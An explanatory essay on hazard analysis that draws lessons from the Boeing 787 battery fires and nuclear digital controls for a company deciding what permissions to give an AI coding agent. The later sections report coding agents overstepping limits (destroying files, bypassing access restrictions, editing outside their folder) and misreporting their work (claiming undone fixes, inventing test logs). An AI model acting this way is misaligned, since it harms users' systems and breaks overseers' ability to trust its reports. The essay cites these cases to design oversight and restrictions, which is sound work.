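The engineers at Tacoma overlooked a way their bridge could behave. Boeing and its suppliers did consider the failure that later set fire to a battery on the 787 airliner, but they were wrong about its consequences.

Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The FAA's rules dealt with older types of battery. The agency knew that phone and electric car makers had had safety problems with lithium-ion cells, and that these cells were more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably. In 2007 it therefore issued nine special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design feature that the normal rules don't adequately cover. One required the design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

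The regulator had thus identified the right hazard four years before the aircraft entered service. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes what happened next in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

Boeing's team used FMEA, fault trees and a related analysis of each function in its safety assessment. The team classed smoke from the battery without fire as hazardous, so its rate had to be below one in 10 million flight hours. Smoke with fire was classed as catastrophic, and its rate had to be below one in a billion flight hours. The team concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire. It expected an internal short circuit to make one cell release smoke, which the ventilation could handle.

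To estimate how often a cell would release gas or smoke, the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, used its experience with about 14,000 similar cells in industrial equipment, none of which had failed. From this, Boeing estimated the rate for the 787 at about one event in 10 million flight hours.

That much experience can support such a low figure. Suppose each industrial cell had run for four years, or about 490 million cell-hours in total. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound would be about 6 failures per billion cell-hours. A 787 has two of these batteries with eight cells each, so the bound for the aircraft would be 16 times higher, or about one failure in 10 million hours. This bound holds only if an hour in an aircraft is no harder on a cell than an hour in a factory. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing how the cells would be used in the two settings. Changes in altitude, for example,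 put stress on a cell that it would never face in industrial equipment.

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic saw flames at the battery case. The aircraft was less than three weeks out of the factory and had flown 169 hours. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. By then, all the 787s in service had flown a total of less than 52,000 hours.

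At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. Two events occurred, which is one per 26,000 hours, or nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but even the lower end of a 95 per cent range is more than 40 times the prediction.

The assumption about what a short circuit would do was wrong as well. In Boston it started in one cell and spread to the other seven. In the notation of a fault tree, write O for an overcharge that causes a fire, S for a short circuit inside a cell, and P for its spread to other cells. The top event, a battery fire, is then

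T = O + S × P

Boeing's team had in effect set P to zero, which removed the second term. As a result, the team protected the battery thoroughly against overcharging but set no requirement for how it should behave if a cell went into thermal runaway.

The main evidence for leaving out P was one test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell to create a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and the neighboring cells got warmer but did not fail. GS Yuasa had used an early version of the battery, at a cool temperature, without the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft. The companies said they had done other nail tests, but the NTSB had no records of them to review.

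After the 2013 events, investigators repeated the test under harsher conditions. At the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C, the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three more batteries. The failure spread in the two they grounded and connected to a charger, as in the aircraft, even though one was at only 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one.

In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while a supplier was charging it, probably because of an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. The battery's monitoring unit was not connected to the charger in the usual way, so the fire did not prove that the finished design was unsafe, but it was a warning and a good reason to do more than one nail test.

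FMEA led the team to list the short circuit. But the method can't supply the entry in the effect column, and the team based that entry on a nail test that did not represent the aircraft. The assessment also did not state its assumption that a failure would stay in one cell, so reviewers at Boeing and the FAA had no explicit claim to challenge. An STPA team that trusted the same test could easily have made the same mistake.

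The FAA grounded the American 787s, and similar orders followed in other countries. Boeing then added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. The enclosure is meant to contain the heat and smoke even if every cell fails, so the new design no longer depends on a failure staying in one cell. This mattered because nobody ever found out what had caused the short circuits. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes a further battery event in January 2014, when a technician in a parked 787 saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage, outside the aircraft, where the new duct is supposed to send it.

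The invoicing company's FMEA could contain a similar assumption. Next to "agent writes a harmful change", the team might put "reviewer rejects it" in the effect column. As the company's version of the nail test, a developer might plant one obvious mistake in a short change on a quiet afternoon, and the reviewer would probably catch it. A better test would use twenty mistakes of different kinds, planted in long changes during a busy week, with the model that will do the work. The company should also limit the damage if the reviewer misses a mistake, for example by making every merge easy to undo.

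### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Unlike Boeing, which accepted too little evidence for a new technology, the American nuclear industry may have demanded too much for digital controls. Most of its plants were built with analog instruments, which use continuous electrical signals and no software.

A nuclear plant has several copies of its important safety equipment. Suppose four channels can each shut down the reactor, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all four is one in a trillion. But suppose all four run the same software, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it contains a fault the emergency will trigger. The chance of losing all four rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is ten million times higher, and adding a fifth channel with the same software would hardly help.

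The fear has some basis in experience. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020) note in *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems* that failures with a shared cause contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in commercial plants. But existing analyses of shared failures in control systems deal mainly with hardware, so people who worried about software had to rely more on reasoning than on counts of failures.

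Reviewers also found digital systems hard to judge. In older systems, they could trace how parts depended on each other by following the wires and pipes. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, the connections in software are less obvious, and an unnoticed one can defeat the purpose of having separate copies. Digital technology also changes too fast to build up the operating history that analog equipment has. The industry had been discussing digital systems since at least the 1990s. In December 2011, the NRC's licensing staff asked the agency's researchers for a technical basis for reviewing hazard analyses of these systems.

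Bao and colleagues describe the approval process as difficult, slow and largely different for each design, partly because neither the industry nor the regulator had much experience. To some extent the problem sustained itself, because slow approval discouraged plants from installing digital systems, which kept the industry and the regulator from gaining the experience that might have made approval faster.

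Meanwhile the analog equipment got older. Spare parts became scarce, maintenance costs rose, and some manufacturers stopped supporting their products. Plants also went without the better accuracy and data handling of digital systems. An owner who puts off an upgrade still runs a risk, but it is easy to overlook because nobody needs permission to keep the old equipment. A good record from the 1980s is also weaker evidence about an instrument that has since aged for decades and had a few parts substituted.

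This doesn't prove that the NRC was biased, because a shared fault in a reactor's shutdown system could be catastrophic and analog systems worked. But the policy would be easier to defend as justified caution if the NRC had demanded equally good evidence that ageing analog equipment was still safe enough.

The policy became more flexible in stages. From 1993, the NRC expected applicants to assume that a software fault could disable the protection system. If that would defeat a safety function, they had to provide a different means of performing it. In 2018, NRC staff issued principles allowing applicants to analyze such a failure with realistic assumptions instead of the most pessimistic ones. In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners agreed to let applicants use risk estimates to justify other ways of dealing with a shared fault, even without a separate automatic backup.

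No decisive experiment preceded this change. Bao and colleagues had reported in 2020 that there was still no agreed method for modelling the reliability of a plant's software. The newer policy lets owners avoid expensive backups that add little safety, but it also gives more weight to numbers that are hard to check. The result can depend mostly on which parts the analysts assume can fail together, as it did in the six organizations' models of an invented plant. An applicant could calculate carefully from an uncertain starting point, as Boeing did.

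### Rules made for novelty

Some regulators and engineers have procedures for deciding how much extra evidence a new design needs, such as special conditions in aviation. The FAA decides whether a feature is novel or unusual, explains why the existing rules are inadequate, and publishes proposed requirements before making them final. These requirements are meant to provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. Everything else on the aircraft stays under the existing rules, so a manufacturer can introduce a new battery without justifying the seats again. The 787 had special conditions on 13 subjects besides its lithium-ion batteries.

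A well-chosen special condition can still fail if nobody connects it to a suitable test. The FAA prohibited uncontrolled heating but approved a test plan that never forced a cell of the finished battery into thermal runaway. The NTSB recommended that the FAA's engineers learn to trace each special condition to the assumptions, design requirements and tests meant to satisfy it. With such a trace, a reviewer could have asked which test showed that a short circuit would not spread, and would have found only the nail test. The NTSB also wanted independent experts to advise on new technology early.

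Analysts from DNV (formerly Det Norske Veritas) took part in the ammonia exercise. DNV has a more general procedure called technology qualification. It published the first version in 2001 as a recommended practice, mainly for offshore oil and gas equipment. A team splits a system into parts and grades each one on how well proven the technology is and how familiar the use is.

| | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven |
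|---|---|---|---|
| Known use | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Use with limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New use | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary standards are enough for parts in grade 1, which have no new technical uncertainties. For the rest, the team looks for ways each part could fail, often with FMEA or HAZOP, and then plans tests or calculations to settle the most important doubts. Finally, it compares the results with requirements it wrote down at the start. If the design changes, the team goes back and assesses the change.

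The 787's cells would have been in grade 4 if the team had counted their industrial service as a limited history, or grade 3 if it had considered them proven. Either grade would have required evidence about the new use, which the NTSB found missing. But grading depends on judgement. GS Yuasa believed that conditions in the aircraft would be similar to those in industry, and a team that accepted this might have treated the use as known and put the cells in grade 1.

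The invoicing company could grade its system in an afternoon. The program that controls access to its files is proven and does its usual job, so it belongs in grade 1. The AI model has a short history and a new use, which puts it in grade 4, and each new version needs another look. The test tool is easy to misjudge because it has worked for years and its code hasn't changed. But until now, a developer has looked at its results before anything went out to customers. Once the agent can merge changes based on those results alone, the tool has a new use and moves from grade 1 to grade 3.

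## How to weigh the methods and choose

The invoicing company still doesn't know what share of its agent's hazards each method would find, and nobody can tell it within the few weeks it has. It can still choose sensibly if it arranges the work so that a wrong guess about the methods does little damage. A procedure for this could have six steps:

1. List how the agent system differs from the systems on which the old method earned its record.
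2. Use the old method on the parts where its assumptions still hold.
3. Add a new method for the rest.
4. Give the two analyses to separate teams and measure how far their lists overlap.
5. Before the teams start, write down which results would change the choice of method or stop the launch.
6. Withhold any permission for which neither analysis gives adequate grounds.

### Where the old assumptions hold

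Reports from people who already use coding agents are a good source for the list of differences. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues that users of such tools had filed on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures. They looked for harm in ordinary work, without an attacker. In 134 cases the agent destroyed code, data or system files, and in 100 it bypassed an access restriction. In 86 it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. One failure can fall into several categories.

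In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then reported that it had undone the change when it hadn't.

The company can use these reports to identify which assumptions to question, but not to work out how often such things happen, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

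| Assumption that suits older equipment | Where it still holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't look for ways around a restriction | The backup server | The agent |
| It may give a wrong reading, but it doesn't invent evidence | The test tool | The agent's account of its own work |
| It stays the same until the company changes it | The program that controls file access | An AI model that the supplier updates |
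| Nobody can give it orders through the material it processes | The invoice printer | An agent that reads strangers' bug reports |

The company can use FMEA for the test tool, the server and the other parts in the middle column. For the new method, STPA is a reasonable first choice, because it covers harm that can happen without an attacker and has at least been tested in some blind trials. The STPA team can then use MAESTRO's threat lists to check the places where outsiders' text reaches the agent.

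The new method should cover the whole system, including the parts FMEA has already covered. If two teams each analyzed half of the system, neither would be responsible for a hazard that spans both halves, such as an agent that edits the test tool's settings.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a company's system has 20 familiar hazards and 10 new ones. The old method finds 80 per cent of the familiar hazards and 10 per cent of the new ones. The new method finds 40 per cent of the familiar hazards. Nobody knows what share of the new ones it finds, but the company considers 60 per cent and 10 per cent equally likely, for an average of 35 per cent.

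We also assume that the analyses are independent, so a miss by one team doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Together, the two methods then miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent of the familiar hazards and 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5 per cent of the new ones. The table gives the number of hazards the company can expect to find. In the last column, each new hazard counts five times because it costs five times as much as a familiar one.

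| | Familiar | New | Total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 16 | 1 | 17 | 21 |
| New method | 8 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 25.5 |
| Old method twice | 19.2 | 1.9 | 21.1 | 28.7 |
| Both methods | 17.6 | 4.15 | 21.75 | 38.35 |

If the company can afford only one analysis, its choice depends on how severe the hazards are. The old method finds more hazards, but the new one has the higher total when hazards are weighted by cost. The totals are equal when a new hazard costs 3.2 times as much as a familiar one. Multiplying by this weight is valid because it is a ratio of costs, whereas a risk priority number multiplies ranks. But the company has to estimate those costs, for example by comparing a day spent correcting invoices with a week spent restoring a database.

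Using both methods costs about twice as much as using one if they take equally long, so the fair comparison is with using the old method twice. By simple count, both methods together find only 0.65 more hazards, which is hardly a reason to train anyone in STPA, but with the weights they lead by nearly 10 points.

The least certain assumption is that the new method has an even chance of being good. If it turned out to find only 10 per cent of new hazards, using the old method twice would be better on either measure. By simple count, the company should use both methods only if it thinks the new one has at least a 36 per cent chance of being good. With the weights, a 7 per cent chance is enough, so even a sceptic could reasonably include it.

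The weighted total also favors using the new method twice, an option few people would consider. This would find only 17.95 hazards, but its weighted total would be 38.55, slightly above the total for using both methods. That lead is too small to rely on, and using the new method twice would miss more than seven familiar hazards, compared with two or three for using both methods. The company would also be relying entirely on the method it knows least about.

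Engineers have had a similar argument about writing two different versions of a program for safety. According to Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, opponents think spending the money on a single version would do as much good, and supporters call this unproven. Popov and Strigini conclude that nobody can settle the argument rationally without an agreed way to estimate the benefit. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018), on tools that help programmers locate bugs, recommends judging a technique by what it adds to existing ones within a time limit. In the example, the new method finds 11.5 hazards alone but adds only 4.75 to the old method's 17. If the second analysis takes ten person-days, each extra hazard takes about two person-days to find.

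### How separate the analyses really are

The calculation for using the old method twice is too favorable because it assumes the two uses are independent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this assumption overstates what a repeated method will find, unless every fault is equally hard to find with it. A hazard that the first FMEA team missed is probably a hard one for FMEA, so the second team is likely to miss it too. In the worst case, the second team finds only the same 17 hazards as the first.

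With two different methods, the assumption can make the estimated total too high or too low. Together they would find between 19.5 hazards, if their findings overlapped as much as possible, and 24.5, if they overlapped as little as possible.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling programs that contained 16 planted faults. Of the students who took part, 27 looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by testing it. On average, a reader missed 42.6 per cent of the faults and a tester 48.3 per cent. From the results for each fault, the researchers calculated what pairs of people would miss:

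| | Share of faults missed | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The mixed pair did best even though testers were worse than readers on average. But the best pairing depends on which faults a program contains. A quarter of the faults were in the labels for train routes, and testers were much better than readers at finding these. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that if such faults made up half of the total, two testers would do slightly better than a mixed pair.

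The calculation simplifies by treating all faults of one type as equally hard to find, which favors the two testers. With separate figures for each fault, two testers would miss about 23 per cent in that case and a mixed pair about 19 per cent. The two testers would do better than the mixed pair only if route faults made up more than about 63 per cent of the faults. A company that doesn't know its mix of hazards therefore has some reason to mix methods, though an experiment with students and planted faults is indirect evidence about agents.

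Using different methods also makes the overlap between the two teams' lists a less misleading guide to what both teams missed. The invented example has 30 hazards. If both teams use the old method, the capture–recapture formula gives a total of about 22, so they would think they had missed one hazard when they had missed nine. If they use different methods, the estimate is about 34 if the new method is good and 24 if it is bad. Both of these estimates are wrong, but the company could tell from either that several hazards are missing from its lists.

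All of this depends on the teams working separately, which is harder if they use AI. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) reviews a growing body of work that uses language models to help with FMEA, STPA and other analyses. This may make a second analysis cheaper, but two teams that rely on the same model may share its blind spots. Tetteh and colleagues, who applied STPA to their own AI analysis tool, also point out that somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. At the invoicing company, at least one team should draw up its first list without AI, from a description that it has checked against the real system.

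### Who has to prove what

If nobody can show how well either method works on agents, the decision may depend on who has to prove their case. One well-known answer is the precautionary principle from environmental policy. Under its weak form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing affordable measures against serious harm. Environmentalists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin issued a stronger statement in 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

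Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports four versions that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. For the coding agent, they might amount to the following rules:

- Uncertainty about the danger is no excuse for having no safeguards.
- The agent's permissions must stay well below the level at which trouble is known to start.
- The agent must have the best available safeguards unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.
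- The agent may not have write access at all unless its supporters show the same.

Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues that the strong one gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. His most familiar example is the "drug lag". A government that demands extensive tests before allowing a new medicine protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them.

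The strong form has the same problem when applied to safety analysis methods. It would forbid the company to rely on either STPA or FMEA, because nobody has proved that either one finds enough of an agent's hazards. It would also forbid keeping the present arrangement, because the developers who copy in the agent's changes by hand make mistakes too.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection, since critics find the weak form trivial and the strong form incoherent. He answers that precautions should be proportionate, meaning that a version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it calls for and must favor cheaper precautions over more expensive ones. Philosophers still dispute the charge of incoherence. For example, Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects a critic's argument for it in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to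 Be Incoherent*.

One rule that might meet Steel's requirements is to give the agent a new permission only when someone has shown that the company could undo the worst plausible damage. Withholding a permission for a few weeks does no comparable harm, because a developer can still merge an urgent security fix, so the rule doesn't prohibit the delay it causes. Under this rule, the company would also take away the database password before it considered cancelling the whole project.

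In a review of Steel's book, Manson worries that Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because he allows caution to influence the research, the choice of decision rule and the final decision. The company could do this too. If the analysts double their estimate of the damage to be safe, and the manager and the approval committee each double it again, the company will treat a $5,000 problem as a $40,000 one. It is better to estimate the damage as accurately as possible and add a safety margin once, where everybody can see it.

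A good practical reason to place the burden on whoever creates the risk is that they may hold most of the information about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, makes this point by following a judge's reasoning in a case about nuclear tests. At the invoicing company, the people who want to give the agent write access should have to justify each permission, because they can inspect its logs and settings and customers can't. But the AI model's developer knows things about the model that the invoicing company doesn't, so the developer should bear part of the burden.

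This burden applies to permissions and shouldn't decide between the methods. If the company required proof only for new methods, it would choose FMEA by default and be no better protected against the new hazards.

How much proof is enough depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, and Steel argues that this is partly a judgement about values. If wrongly granting a permission would be 20 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the company should grant it only if it is more than 20/21, or about 95 per cent, confident that the permission is safe. If wrongly granting it would be only twice as bad, 67 per cent is enough. The agent could therefore start editing help pages on much weaker evidence than it would need to edit the billing code.

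### Trying the new method where mistakes are cheap

To address its doubts about the new method, the company could first try the method on a system that can't do much harm, such as an agent that maintains an internal glossary.

In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that analysts usually express it as an expected gain in money, if the decision maker is risk-neutral. The company can measure it in hazards found instead. In the invented example, if the company had to choose now, it would use both methods and expect to find 21.75 hazards. If it could first learn how good the new method is, it would use both methods in the good case and find 24 hazards, or use the old method twice in the bad case and find 21.1. The average is 22.55, so the information is worth 0.8 more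 hazards found.

A real trial gives less certain information. Suppose somebody outside the teams plants five new kinds of hazard in the glossary agent's design, such as a test file that the agent can edit. The company decides in advance to adopt the new method if the team finds at least two. If finding one hazard doesn't affect the chance of finding another, a method that finds 60 per cent of such hazards would pass about 91 per cent of the time, and one that finds 10 per cent would fail about 92 per cent of the time. This trial is worth about 0.6 hazards.

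The company can reuse the result for its next agent, and over ten similar systems the gain would be about six hazards. That makes several days of work easier to justify than they would be for a single system. If the company published the result, other companies would benefit too.

The trial helps with this choice only if some result would change it. A manager who intends to use both methods regardless would do better to spend the time on the analysis itself. The trial's evidence is also indirect in GRADE's sense, because the glossary agent differs from the coding agent. The planted hazards show only how well the method finds hazards that somebody had already thought of.

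### Rules to set before anyone sees the lists

A team that uses two methods can pick whichever gives the easier answer. Suppose each method has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe launch, and that these mistakes are independent. The team will go ahead with 36 per cent of unsafe launches if it needs only one method to clear them, but with 4 per cent if it needs both.

The company should therefore combine the two lists and keep each hazard listed until somebody fixes it or gives evidence that it can't occur. This will produce more false alarms, so the company also needs a quick way to dismiss an entry, such as a test that shows the agent can't reach the file in question.

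Somebody outside the project should approve the rules. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticizes AI developers on related grounds, because they choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and then judge their own safeguards sufficient. A small company can't hire a panel of experts, but it can ask a developer who works on another product to keep a dated copy of the rules and decide whether the results meet them.

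The written rules might include these:

- If the STPA team finds no serious hazard that the FMEA team missed, the company will use only FMEA for the next similar agent.
- If either team finds a way for the agent to change its own permissions, the launch stops until the company has removed it.
- If the overlap suggests that more than ten hazards are missing, both teams get another day.

The first rule also limits the cost, because the company won't keep paying for a second method that adds nothing. But a single failure may be the team's fault, so the company should check how the team used the method before dropping it.

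Two analyses can also produce a lot of paperwork that makes people feel safe without making them any safer. Requiring every entry to lead to a design change, a test, or a signed reason for doing nothing would work better than a page limit, which a team could meet by leaving out hazards. The outside developer can then check a random sample of twenty entries to see whether the changes exist.

Companies also have a reason to record too few dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against recording them, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They argue that documentation improves behavior when outsiders examine it, and that companies will tend to suppress it if nobody requires it. A reviewer should therefore be as concerned about a short list of dangers as about a long one.

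If a regulator or a customer's auditor accepts only a familiar method, the company can submit an FMEA table with the hazards from STPA added as extra rows and the full scenarios attached. HAZCADS similarly puts STPA's unsafe commands into an ordinary fault tree. An auditor who doesn't know STPA can still read a row about an agent that merges code after an outdated test, and ask what the company has done about it. The auditor may be less able to judge whether the STPA was thorough, so the company should also report how the team carried it out and what it found in the trial.

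### When neither method is good enough

In the invented example, using both methods still leaves an expected 8.25 hazards undiscovered, of which 5.85 are new. Full write access would not be justified with that many hazards undiscovered, however carefully the lists were compared.

Other industries handle this by requiring developers to show that the risk is below a limit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of American nuclear reactors, whose designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. It adds that gaps in scientific understanding make a full safety case impossible for AI models much more advanced than those of 2025. Although the invoicing company can't make such a case for its agent in general, it can make one for a narrow claim. For example, it can show that the agent can't delete the customer database because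 nothing on the agent's machine has access to it.

A safety case can also leave out important risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests reviewing the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. A developer who works on another product could write a short risk case in a day.

Restricting what the agent can do has the great advantage of protecting against hazards nobody has found. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that chose an oversized cloud database at 375 dollars a month. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill arrived for 2,400 dollars instead of about 30. A spending limit would have prevented most of the overspending, even if no analyst had imagined that an agent might choose the wrong database.

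The restrictions have to work without the agent's cooperation. In another of the 547 cases, an agent left its assigned folder and changed files in a separate project. The company should run its agent on a separate machine, under an account that can't open the other files, instead of relying on written instructions.

More than 65 per cent of the failures occurred while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Developers may use agents most for these tasks, so this doesn't show that the tasks are the most dangerous. Still, the company could begin by letting its agent merge changes to help pages, with an automatic way to undo each one. It could let the agent merge changes to invoice templates after 3,000 varied and realistic trial changes without harm. If the trials were independent, that result would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1 per cent. Developers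 would continue to merge changes to the billing code and the file that controls who may see which customer's invoices.

This slows the company down, and some of the changes that wait for a developer would have been harmless. The company should record how many changes developers approve without correction, because a long series of them is evidence for relaxing a restriction. When the supplier replaces the AI model, the agent should go back to the help pages until the company has repeated the trials.
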